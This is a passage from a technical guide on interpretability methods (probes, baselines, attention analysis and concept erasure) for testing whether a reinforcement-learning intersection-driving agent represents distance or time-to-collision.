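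In their artificial text task, Ravichander and colleagues similarly made sure that no string appeared in both the training and test sets, or in both the network's data and the probe's data.

### Raw inputs and untrained copies

The raw-input baseline is the same ridge regression fitted to the network's inputs, on the same episodes and with its own λ. For a probe on the pooled ego vector, the baseline should receive the rows of both cars. If the baseline does as well as the probe on the activations, the network may have just passed its inputs along.

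Beating this baseline is not enough. The inputs for two cars are 14 numbers, while the pooled ego vector has 64, each a non-linear function of the inputs. A linear probe can add up these functions to approximate a curve that a linear fit on the inputs cannot, even if the functions are arbitrary. A random encoder supplies dozens of different non-linear functions of each car's position, and a random attention layer multiplies numbers from the two cars when it compares queries with keys.

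To measure how much this arbitrary mixing contributes, the researcher builds an untrained network of the same shape with fresh random weights, runs it on the same scenes, and fits the same probe. One random network may be unusually good or bad, so it is better to use at least 20, which takes little compute for the small intersection agent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. If B random networks are probed and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

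p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p is 1/21 = 0.048 with 20 random networks, and 1/101 = 0.0099 with 100.

The paper tried the test on a small language model. Ridge probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. Probes on the input word embeddings already reached an R² of about 0.45. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

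In that case, the inputs were a stronger baseline than the random network. The order is probably reversed for distance when the inputs are relative coordinates, so both baselines are needed.

The researcher can also keep the trained encoder and randomise only the attention layer. Any advantage the fully trained network still has then comes from what the attention layer learned. Probing partly trained copies can show whether R² rises at the point in training when the agent stops crashing. Randomly rotating the activations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests, is of little use here because a ridge probe scores almost the same after a rotation.

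### Shuffled and arbitrary labels

A probe might also score well because it memorises labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this for probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can only learn the labels by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

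A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues consider low selectivity inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have relied on the property in question.

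Driving scenes have no vocabulary, so the method needs adapting. The simplest version shuffles the distances among all the scenes and refits the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times for probes of geographical knowledge and reports 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task). This adds little for a linear probe with plenty of data, because the shuffled probe can only learn the mean, and with squared errors the formula then gives R² again. Shuffling is still worth doing because it is quick and a shuffled probe with an R² well above 0 usually indicates a bug. But it won't detect near copies of training frames in the test set, since shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring frames' labels.

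Training a probe to predict an arbitrary number assigned to each episode, the same for all its frames, detects copies of training episodes in the test set. The probe can predict this number only by recognising the episode, so R² should be about 0 if whole episodes are held out. A higher value means that the test set contains copies.

A third version helps separate TTC from distance. The researcher shuffles the TTCs only among scenes with nearly the same distance, such as those between 30 and 32 m, and refits the probe. This probe can still learn the average TTC at each distance, so its score shows how well it can predict TTC from distance alone. Any improvement the real probe makes on that score comes from information other than distance.

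This follows the pattern of *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). The nuisance variable there is a state's position in a language model's chain of reasoning. One control gives every position an arbitrary label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat the shuffled-label control.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random word labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that clearly identify a word make its label easier to memorise. Likewise, a high score on arbitrary episode numbers may partly reflect how precisely the activations record where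 every car is.

### A small non-linear probe

Distance and time-to-collision are exact functions of the inputs, so a large enough non-linear probe can calculate them itself, either from the inputs or from any activations that preserve the inputs. A high score from such a probe therefore shows that the activations preserve the positions and speeds, but it reveals very little about what the network did with them.

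*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) trained probes on agents that drive through a simulated junction, to predict whether another car is also next to the junction. Probes with two and three layers did about equally well, and the paper used three because they are more powerful in principle. That choice makes sense for changing the agents' behavior, but it would be a poor one for testing whether the agents compute the answer, because the probe might compute it instead.

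A small non-linear probe is still useful if the researcher fits one to the inputs and another to the activations. If a probe with 5 hidden units predicts time-to-collision from the activations as accurately as one with 50 does from the inputs, the network has already done some of the calculation. If both probes need 50 hidden units, the comparison gives no evidence that it has.

Hewitt and Liang found that cutting a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made it more selective. Accuracy on the real labels barely changed, from 97.3% to 97.2%, while accuracy on the random labels fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably make probes more selective.

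### Removing distance, closing speed and the chosen action

A probe may predict time-to-collision (TTC) from activations that encode only distance and closing speed separately, or only whether the agent is about to brake. To check for this, the researcher first uses linear regression to predict inverse TTC from the true distance, the true closing speed and the chosen action, then trains the probe to predict the residual from the activations.

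The first prediction should add one curve for distance to another for closing speed, without multiplying or dividing the two quantities. If it could combine them freely, it would predict TTC perfectly and leave nothing to probe for. The researcher can fit each curve by sorting its quantity into narrow bins and giving every bin its own adjustment.

Four of the crossed scenes described earlier show what the best such sum misses:

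| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Inverse TTC (per s) | Best sum (per s) | Left over (per s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | +0.11 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.05 | −0.06 | +0.11 |

The leftover is positive for a near, fast car and for a far, slow one, and negative for the other two combinations. Neither the gap, the speed, nor their sum predicts it, so a probe that does must be reading activations that already combine gap and speed in some other way. Random networks also contain some such combinations, so the untrained copies need the same test.

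Removing the chosen action is a strict control. If the agent brakes because TTC is short, its action carries information about TTC, so removing the action also removes some of that information. A result that survives this control is therefore strong evidence, but the result may shrink even if the agent does compute TTC.

### Crossed scenes and unfamiliar traffic

For the next test, the researcher applies a probe fitted on ordinary traffic to the crossed scenes without refitting it. Suppose nearly all cars in ordinary traffic approach at about 8 m/s. A probe that reads distance and divides it by 8 will then predict TTC very well there. But for a car 30 m away approaching at 20 m/s, it will predict 3.75 seconds instead of 1.5.

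Testing the probe on unfamiliar traffic, such as more cars, other starting positions or a different road, can reveal that it relies on a proxy nobody thought to control for. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar test of probes that detect harmful requests to a language model. The probe for one model was 99.6% accurate on data like its training data, but only 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two unseen collections of harmful requests. The paper suggests that the probes had learned surface patterns in the wording.

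If the probe fails on unfamiliar traffic, it may have relied on a proxy, or the agent may represent the quantity differently there or not at all. Refitting the probe on part of the unfamiliar traffic helps to tell these apart. If the new probe also fails, the quantity is probably not available in linear form. If it succeeds, the quantity is decodable there, but the original probe did not capture it in a form that carries over.

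### Two invented results

Suppose a researcher probes the intersection agent's pooled ego vector for the distance to the only other car. The coordinates are relative, and the distances have a standard deviation of 20 m. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Probe fitted on | R² on held-out episodes | Range of R² | Typical error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.02 | – | 19.8 |
| Untrained copies (average of 20) | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 6.3 |
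| Trained agents (average of 5) | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 5.3 |
| Trained agents, shuffled distances | 0.00 | – | 20.0 |

R² rises from 0.02 in the inputs to 0.93 in the trained network, but it also reaches 0.90 in untrained networks (second row), so most of the rise doesn't depend on training. Without that row, the result would look like a discovery, because the shuffled distances rule out an obvious bug. Training reduced the typical error by 1 m, and the weakest trained agent does no better than the average untrained copy.

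A trained agent that scores 0.93 beats all 20 untrained copies, so its p-value is 0.048. That shows only that the difference is unlikely to be chance. A difference of just 0.03 can pass the test if the untrained copies all score about the same. Distance can be decoded from these agents, but there is little sign that they compute it.

In the second case, the target is inverse TTC, the coordinates are absolute, and the ego vehicle's position varies. The numbers are again invented. The third row is a linear fit on the true distance and closing speed, and the fourth column is for the part of inverse TTC left after removing distance, closing speed and the chosen action.

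| Probe fitted on | R² on held-out episodes | R² on crossed scenes | R² for the remainder | Error for TTCs of 1 to 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.3 s |
| Untrained copies (average of 20) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.9 s |
| True distance and closing speed | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.5 s |
| Trained agents (average of 5) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.2 s |

The R² of 0.94 is almost the same as the 0.93 in the first table, but it is much stronger evidence that the agent computes TTC. It is 0.46 higher than for the untrained copies, and it barely drops on the crossed scenes. It is also higher than any sum of the true distance and closing speed could reach. The probe predicts nearly half of what such a sum leaves unexplained, while the untrained copies capture almost none of it. If all five agents show the same pattern, it is reasonable to conclude that they compute TTC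 or something very close to it. We would still not know whether they use it to decide when to brake.

### The dispute over probe accuracy

Most of these controls came out of a debate among language model researchers. Early work often assumed that a model relied on any property a probe could find. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the objections. A basic one is that a score such as 87.8 means nothing without a comparison. A deeper one is that the model may not use the information the probe finds.

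Ravichander and colleagues supported the second objection with an artificial task. A network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe on the network's activations could still predict whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information while doing the task equally well. An agent with spare capacity may therefore encode a lot of information about the traffic that it doesn't need.

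*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance. The paper argues that methods for interpreting neural networks have a similar problem, and gives examples in which several of them, including probes, produce plausible explanations of random networks.

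In one of its experiments, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of the language model BERT. At every layer, the probes clearly beat random guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. A researcher who tries five layers, three forms of TTC and four choices of vehicle runs 60 tests. If there is nothing to find, about three of them will still reach p < 0.05 by chance.

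Pimentel and colleagues reply that probing should measure how much information the activations hold, which calls for the most powerful probe available. Voita and Titov would instead measure how much effort the extraction takes, by counting the bits needed to describe the property given the activations. Other researchers alter the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and Belinkov reports that their results are mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its grammar on test sentences, which suggests that the model used what the probe had found. When Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read easily, the model's performance often barely dropped.

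The first reply doesn't help for distance and TTC. The inputs determine both quantities exactly, so a powerful enough probe could recover them from the inputs alone, and no layer could add information about them. A network can, however, make them easier to read, and a linear probe with baselines measures how easy they are to read. Belinkov similarly concludes that probes in general support relative claims about how easy a property is to extract much better than absolute claims about how good a representation is.

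The probes for latitude and longitude passed the test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The paper also cautions that a layer that does no better than a random one may still contain the information, because much of it was already in the inputs.

### When the probe finds nothing

A low R² doesn't prove that the agent fails to represent the quantity, because a linear probe can miss information that is there. Belinkov quotes earlier papers that concluded from a poor probe result that the information was missing. Ravichander and colleagues also think that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, since a model can hardly rely on information it doesn't have.

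The network may store distance in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose the pooled ego vector holds the distance to the car on the left along one direction and the distance to the car on the right along another. A probe for the distance to the nearest car has to pick the smaller of the two, which a linear probe can't do, though separate linear probes for each car would succeed. The agent may instead track a related quantity, such as the time until a car reaches the crossing point, or only whether impact is less than 2 seconds away.

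A low R² can also result from test scenes whose TTCs vary too little. If the TTCs have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, a probe with a typical error of 0.4 seconds has an R² of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. With the same error and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, R² is 0.98.

Two checks make a negative result more believable. The first is to probe the layer before the decoder's last step for the value of SLOWER. If that step is linear, as it usually is, the value is a linear function of that layer, so the probe should recover it almost perfectly. If it doesn't, the recording or the fitting is at fault. The second is to train a network of the same shape to output TTC from the same inputs, then probe it at the same place on the same scenes. If the probe finds TTC in that network but not in the agent, the method works and the agent probably lacks a linear representation of TTC at that place. It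 could still represent TTC non-linearly or at another layer.

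## What attention patterns and weights can show

Attention weights, unlike a probe, are part of the agent's own computation, but they may not show which objects affect its decisions. A researcher can track how these weights change as the traffic moves, or study the trained parameters that produce them.

### What the two heads attend to

Leurent and Mercat plotted the attention weights of their agent's two heads while it turned left across traffic. One head attended to vehicles coming from the left, and the other to vehicles in front and to the right. Both gave more weight to vehicles likely to hit the ego vehicle and little to those that were far away or had no conflict with it. The weight on a vehicle tended to rise as it came closer.

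Two of their scenes are more informative. In one, the ego vehicle has stopped at the junction, and its attention is on an approaching car whose destination is still unclear. As soon as the car's heading shows that it will turn right, the attention drops and the agent accelerates. In the other, a car from the left passes the ego vehicle, and the left-hand head immediately switches to the next car from that side. Once the junction is clear, the attention goes to the ego vehicle.

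Rising attention fits many quantities because they all change together as a car approaches. This table follows a car 2 m wide that heads straight for the ego vehicle at 8 m/s:

| Distance (m) | TTC (s) | Expansion rate (degrees per s) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 14.3 |

A head will put more and more weight on the car if it follows any of these columns, but also if it follows the agent's value estimate or attends more to cars in a certain part of the map.

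The turning car rules out the possibility that the head follows distance alone, because the head stops attending to the car when it turns, even though its distance hardly changes at that moment. But the drop in attention fits time-to-collision, the distance at closest approach, and a simple rule that ignores cars pointing away from the ego vehicle's path. Leurent and Mercat also picked these single scenes as illustrations and did not measure how closely attention follows any quantity.

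### Measuring attention against risk

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents driving through recorded traffic attend more to other vehicles when collision risk is higher. They turned the shortest time-to-collision in each scene into a risk score, which is 0 at 3 seconds or more and rises to 1 at impact, and correlated it with the share of attention on other vehicles. In the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough, the average rank correlation within a scenario was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.44.

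Pooling all the time steps from all 50 scenarios gave a correlation of only 0.09, because differences between scenarios in their usual levels of risk and attention hide what happens within each one. Studies relating attention to time-to-collision should therefore compare moments within an episode.

The correlation barely changed when they controlled for the number of vehicles (from 0.26 to 0.25). They did not control for distance, so a head that tracks distance would explain the result about as well as one that tracks TTC. They also summed the attention to all the other vehicles, so the extra attention may not have gone to the car with the shortest TTC. Their formula for closing speed multiplies the difference in speeds by the cosine of an angle. If that is the angle between the two headings, as the notation suggests, a car crossing at right angles has a closing speed of 0 and adds nothing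 to the risk score, which would make the score a poor choice for an intersection.

The agent's reward penalized TTCs below 1.5 seconds, so the agent had a direct reason to track TTC. A second agent, trained without that penalty, had almost the same correlation in one scenario (0.76 versus 0.77), but in five others its correlation was negative while the first agent's was positive. Evidently, agents with similar driving ability can still differ in their attention.

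*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) comes closer to Dahra's question. It claims that one head of a highway-driving agent encodes the positions of neighbouring vehicles, while another attends only to the car ahead. However, the agent's reward includes the distance to the car ahead, and its input includes each neighbour's position relative to its own, so the first head could be following that input.

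### What a head needs to rank cars by distance

A head's score multiplies numbers from the ego vehicle by numbers from another car, which is just what squared distance requires when the coordinates are absolute. Let **p**₀ be the ego vehicle's position and **p**ᵢ the other car's. Then

−|**p**₀ − **p**ᵢ|² = 2**p**₀·**p**ᵢ − |**p**₀|² − |**p**ᵢ|²

The negative squared distance from the agent at **p**₀ to car i at **p**ᵢ, −|**p**₀ − **p**ᵢ|² = 2**p**₀·**p**ᵢ − |**p**₀|² − |**p**ᵢ|², is highest for the nearest car. The |**p**₀|² term is the same for every car, so the softmax cancels it. Adding a constant C to every score multiplies every exponential by e^C, and dividing by their sum removes that factor. The head therefore needs only 2**p**₀·**p**ᵢ − |**p**ᵢ|², which is the dot product of a query (2x₀, 2y₀, −1) and a key (xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ² + yᵢ²). The query and key each use 3 of the 32 numbers available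 to each head.

Suppose the ego vehicle is at (0, 10), car A at (0, 4) and car B at (8, 10).

| Car | Distance (m) | 2**p**₀·**p**ᵢ | xᵢ² + yᵢ² | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| B | 8 | 200 | 164 | 36 |

The full score correctly ranks A first. The dot product alone gives 80 and 200, which reverses the order, because it is larger for cars far from the map's origin in the direction of the ego vehicle.

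Whether the attention score can rank cars all around the ego vehicle by distance therefore depends on whether the key can encode xᵢ² + yᵢ². A purely linear encoder can't supply this term, because no weighted sum of xᵢ, yᵢ and the other inputs equals a sum of squares. With such an encoder, the score for a given ego state is a weighted sum of the other car's seven inputs. That score can rank cars by nearness in a single straight lane, where their order depends on only one coordinate, but not when they are all around the ego vehicle.

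A non-linear encoder can approximate the squares. Between layers, many networks apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A sum of eight ReLU units with suitable weights stays within 0.016 of x² for every x between −1 and 1, and the encoder has 64 units per layer.

One of Leurent and Mercat's scenes hints that their encoder is not linear. In that scene, the left-hand head switched from one car to a second as the first one passed. If both cars had the same lane, speed and heading, and the ego vehicle stood still, a linear encoder would rule out this switch, because the difference between the cars' scores would depend only on the constant gap between them. The evidence is weak because the cars' speeds and the ego vehicle's state may have changed as the first car passed.

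Distance can't be the whole score in that agent, however. The ego vehicle has a key too, and its distance to itself is 0. In the example above, its score would be 2 × 100 − 100 = 100, which beats both cars. With one encoder shared by all vehicles, as Leurent and Mercat describe it, a head that ranked strictly by distance would always put the most weight on the ego vehicle. Their heads did so only when nothing else mattered. (Dahra's replica has a separate encoder for the ego vehicle, which could give it a lower score.)

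Relative coordinates make the task easier. With them, car A's row contains (0, −6) and car B's contains (8, 0), so the negative squared distances, −36 and −64, depend on the key alone. The query only has to supply a constant, but the encoder still has to square its inputs.

### Why time-to-collision is harder

A score is a sum of terms, while TTC is a ratio. Logarithms turn one into the other. With distance d and closing speed c,

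−log TTC = log c − log d

The softmax then exponentiates the score, which gives e^(log c − log d) = c/d, the inverse TTC. If one car is 5 seconds from impact and another is 12, a head with this score would weight them in the ratio 12 to 5, giving them 71% and 29% of the attention they share. Log TTC is undefined for cars that aren't approaching, so the head would need some other way to give them a very low score.

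An attention score that uses distance d and closing speed c directly, instead of their logarithms, can rank cars in the wrong order by TTC. For example, the score 5c − d is 0 for every car with a TTC of 5 seconds, whether it is 30 m away at 6 m/s or 15 m away at 3 m/s. But it is −10 for a car 30 m away at 4 m/s and −5 for a car 10 m away at 1 m/s. The second car gets more attention, although it is 10 seconds from impact and the first is only 7.5.

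With relative coordinates, each car's row contains its relative position and velocity, so the encoder could learn rough versions of log c and log d. With absolute coordinates, both quantities depend on two rows that the network has not yet combined. Squared distance can be written as a sum of a few products of ego terms and other-car terms, but its logarithm cannot, so the head could only approximate a ranking by TTC. If an agent with a single attention layer and absolute coordinates computes TTC accurately, it probably finishes the calculation in the decoder.

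### Dahra's reading of the weights

Dahra looked for a distance calculation in the trained parameters. Each of the replica's encoders has two layers, and Dahra multiplied the two layers' weight matrices to get one table per encoder. The table should show how strongly each of the seven inputs affects the embedding. Compared with an untrained network, the trained ego encoder had large weights on the vehicle's y coordinate and the cosine of its heading. The encoder for other vehicles had large weights on x, y, the velocity along y and the sine of the heading.

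The next step combined these tables with the attention layer, an approach taken from research on language models. A "query-key" matrix shows which pairs of inputs raise the attention score when multiplied together. An "output-value" matrix shows how an attended vehicle's inputs would raise or lower the three action values. In the query-key matrix, Dahra found large positive entries pairing the ego vehicle's y with the other vehicle's x, y and y velocity, and took them as an unverified hint of a distance metric.

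Expanding squared distance shows that ranking vehicles by distance needs a positive entry for y₀yᵢ and no entry for y₀xᵢ. Dahra found a positive y₀yᵢ entry, but also a y₀xᵢ entry. The positive entry for the ego vehicle's y and the other vehicle's y velocity isn't part of distance either, but it appears in the formula for how fast two vehicles approach each other. The matrix therefore contains parts of both calculations, plus the y₀xᵢ entry, which fits neither. It cannot show the decisive term, xᵢ² + yᵢ², because it only lists products of one ego input and one input of the other vehicle.

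Another problem is that Dahra's formula, as written, uses the same encoder's table on both sides. In the network, the query comes from the ego encoder and the other vehicles' keys come from the other encoder, so a matrix for ego–other pairs has to use both encoders' tables.

Multiplying the weight matrices of the encoder layers can mislead when there is a nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, between them. Suppose two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them. The result is |x|, the distance along one axis, but the product of the weight matrices is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which would suggest that the encoder ignores x.

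This encoder probably has a ReLU or a similar non-linear function between its layers, though descriptions of it conflict. Leurent and Mercat call it linear but list two layers of 64 units, and two linear layers with nothing between them can compute nothing that a single linear layer can't. Dahra's printout labels both encoders "MultiLayerPerceptron", a term that normally implies a non-linear function between layers. It lists no such function, but printouts of this kind often omit functions without trained parameters. The same label appears in an example configuration in Leurent's *A collection of Reinforcement Learning agents* (2018), the software that implements the agent. Cao and Yun (2022), in *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, also describe the vehicle encoders in their variant of the agent as multilayer perceptrons.

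A researcher can quickly test whether the encoder in a particular copy of the network is linear apart from its constants by feeding it two rows of numbers u and v, their sum, and a row of zeros. If it is, its output E satisfies E(u) + E(v) = E(u + v) + E(0) for every u and v, so a single clear failure proves that the encoder is non-linear.

The hint has a problem whether or not the encoder is linear. If the encoder is linear, the multiplied matrices describe it correctly, but the key can't contain the squares, so no head can rank cars by distance in every direction. If the encoder is non-linear, a head might be able to, but the multiplied matrices don't describe the encoder correctly.

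Dahra also merged the four heads into one matrix for simplicity. But each head applies its own softmax, so the summed scores are a quantity the network never calculates, and opposite patterns cancel. A merged entry of +2 could mean +0.5 in every head, or +5 in one head and −1 in the other three. Leurent and Mercat's two heads attended to different sides of the junction, so differences between heads are quite likely. Computing one matrix per head would easily fix this.

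Dahra's last method, integrated gradients, avoids both problems because it runs the whole network. It moves the input in small steps from a baseline, such as all zeros, to its real value. At each step, it measures how sensitive the output is to each input feature, then adds up the results. On average over 30 episodes, presence, x, y and heading mattered most in the trained agent, while every feature was negligible in the untrained one. This shows that the action values depend on where the other cars are, as they would under a distance rule, a TTC rule or a rule that checks whether a box on the map is empty. Velocity was not among the features that mattered most, which counts slightly against TTC. But the other cars all enter at about 8 m/s, so their headings already reveal most of their velocity.

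### Whether attention explains the action

Even if an attention head ranked cars perfectly by distance, it might have little influence on what the agent does. In 2019, language model researchers debated whether attention weights show which inputs influence a model's output. According to Benabdelouahad and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often don't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, while Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights can be informative if researchers validate them properly. Wan and colleagues write that Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument depended on what counts as an explanation, which they said has to take the whole model into account.

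Attention weights alone don't show how much each vehicle affects the agent's action, because each vehicle contributes its weight times its value. Suppose only one direction in a head's output affects SLOWER. If car A has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 along that direction, it contributes 0.06. If car B has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2, it contributes 0.2. B has more than three times the effect of A, even though a drawing of the attention would show a thicker line to A.

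*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni et al., 2023) reports that the agent's attention stays close to the ego vehicle while its decisions take in a wider area. If so, a researcher who looked only at attention would be partly wrong to conclude that the agent relies mostly on nearby cars.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues avoid the dispute by claiming only that the reward shapes where attention goes. For distance and TTC, the dispute is about the difference between computing a quantity and using it. A head's scores can show that it ranks cars by distance even if the decoder doesn't use the ranking, but showing that the action depends on the ranking requires a separate test.

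### Testing the scores

The first test uses the scores before the softmax. The weights are less suitable because a car's weight falls when another car appears, even if the first car has not changed. The researcher records each head's score for every car over many crossed scenes and subtracts the ego vehicle's score, since only differences between scores affect the weights. If the software saves only the weights, the logarithm of the ratio of a car's weight to the ego vehicle's weight gives the same difference.

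The researcher then fits these scores to each candidate quantity in turn: squared distance, closing speed, inverse TTC, log TTC, the distance at closest approach, expansion rate, and a weighted sum of the inputs. The quantity that best predicts the scores in held-out scenes is the best candidate. Each head and each direction of approach needs a separate fit, because the scores of a head that specialises in cars from the left may depend on distance for those cars and on nothing in particular for others. Fitting the scores of untrained copies of the agent in the same way shows how good a fit can arise by chance.

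A simpler test puts two cars in one scene, one 30 m away with a closing speed of 6 m/s and the other 15 m away with a closing speed of 3 m/s. Both are 5 seconds from impact. A head that ranks by time-to-collision splits its attention evenly between them, a head that ranks by distance attends more to the nearer car, and a head that ranks by closing speed attends more to the faster one. Swapping the cars' sides and averaging the results controls for any bias the head has toward one side.

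### Blocking attention to one car

The second test checks whether attention to a car affects the agent's action. The researcher sets the attention score for one car to minus infinity, which makes its weight 0, and records how the action values change. If blocking an approaching car raises the value of FASTER above that of SLOWER, the agent was slowing down because of that car.

Blocking attention to one object increases the weights on the others, and the researcher needs to control for this. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the ego vehicle, 0.6 for car A and 0.1 for car B. If A is blocked, the softmax rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, so B's weight is two and a half times what it was. Part of the change in the action values may come from B. The researcher can avoid this by leaving the weights alone and replacing A's value vector with the average value vector of cars in other scenes.

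In the intersection agent, other cars reach the decoder only through the attention layer, so blocking a car in every head has the same effect as deleting it from the scene. Repeating this over crossed scenes shows whether the car's effect on the action values depends on its distance or its TTC, but doesn't show where the network computes either quantity. Blocking one head at a time gives more specific evidence. If the left-hand head's scores follow distance, and blocking that head alone removes most of a left-hand car's effect on SLOWER, then the head's ranking of cars by distance probably affects the action.

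Wan and colleagues describe an earlier use of the same idea, for a network that steers from camera images. Its developers masked the attended regions one after another and measured how much worse the steering became. Some of the regions were spurious, and removing them left a simpler and more accurate map of what the network relied on.

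## Changing the represented value and watching the behaviour

Blocking attention to a car removes information about its distance, speed and presence at once. To find out whether the agent uses a particular quantity, the researcher has to change that quantity inside the network without changing the others. Erasure, steering and interchange are three ways to do this.

### Erasure

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues erase a property from a language model's activations and check whether the model's predictions change, as they should if the model used the property. For the intersection agent, the researcher would erase TTC from the pooled ego vector at every decision step and see whether the agent still avoids collisions.

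The simplest method removes all variation along the probe's weights w. If h̄ is the average of the activations over all scenes, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w·(h − h̄)) w / |w|²

The probe now gives the same reading in every scene, but a new probe may still find the quantity elsewhere in the activations. Suppose one activation equals the distance minus its average, and a second equals the first plus unrelated noise of the same variance. The best probe uses only the first activation, so this method erases only that one. A new probe can still recover distance from the second with an R² of 0.5.

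The researcher could repeat the procedure until no probe works. In this example, the second round would delete the second activation, including the part unrelated to distance. If that part was something the agent needs, such as a car's heading, the agent would drive worse because it lost that information rather than the distance.

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives a formula that needs only one round. Let c be the list of covariances between each activation and the quantity. For a single quantity and an ordinary regression probe, the formula reduces to

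h′ = h − (w·(h − h̄)) c / (w·c)

The probe still determines how much to subtract, but the subtraction is along c. In the example, this removes the distance from both activations and leaves the noise intact. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the method as the smallest average squared change that prevents linear probes from recovering the value. A non-linear probe may still recover it, and so may the agent's decoder, if the decoder is non-linear.

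When the true value y is known, as it is in a simulator, *LEACE* describes a more precise version, which predicts each activation from y by linear regression and keeps only the errors.

### When erasure removes too much

If erasing TTC makes the agent crash, the agent needed something that the erasure removed, but that may not have been TTC. Distance and TTC are correlated even in crossed scenes, so erasing one damages the other.

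Consider an agent whose activations hold just two numbers. The first is +1 for a near car and −1 for a far one, and the second is +1 for a fast car and −1 for a slow one. The agent brakes whenever the first number is positive, so it uses only distance. Erasing inverse TTC with the *LEACE* formula has this effect:

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Activations before | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
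| 10 | 8 | +1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 2 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 40 | 8 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 40 | 2 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The agent no longer brakes for the near, fast car, which is the most dangerous of the four. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent used time-to-collision.

The remedy is to erase only the part of inverse TTC that is left after removing the separate effects of distance and closing speed. In these four scenes, that part has no covariance with either activation, so erasing it leaves the distance-only agent unchanged. If an agent does change after this erasure, the evidence that it combines the two quantities is much better. (SPLINCE, a later method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes, works along similar lines. It erases one quantity while preserving the activations' covariance with another.)

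*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) reports the same kind of false alarm in language models. It proves that, under certain conditions, a probe puts weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then also removes part of the correlated features.

Kumar and colleagues also tested classifiers they had trained not to use a concept. One was trained to judge whether a sentence contradicted another without using the presence of negation words such as "never". Repeatedly erasing this concept should not have affected the classifier, but its accuracy fell to random guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the false conclusion that the classifier relied on negation.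 The researchers tested repeated erasure and a method based on adversarial training, and only conjectured that other probe-based methods fail in the same way.

Their sanity check also works for driving. The researcher trains a network with the agent's architecture to follow the rule "brake when an object is within 15 m", then erases time-to-collision (TTC) from it. The rule depends only on distance, so if the network's braking changes, the erasure is removing more than TTC.

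### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations to change the probe's reading by a chosen amount Δ. The reading changes by the dot product of the added vector with w, so the shortest vector that works is Δ·w/|w|², which is parallel to w and has length |Δ|/|w|.

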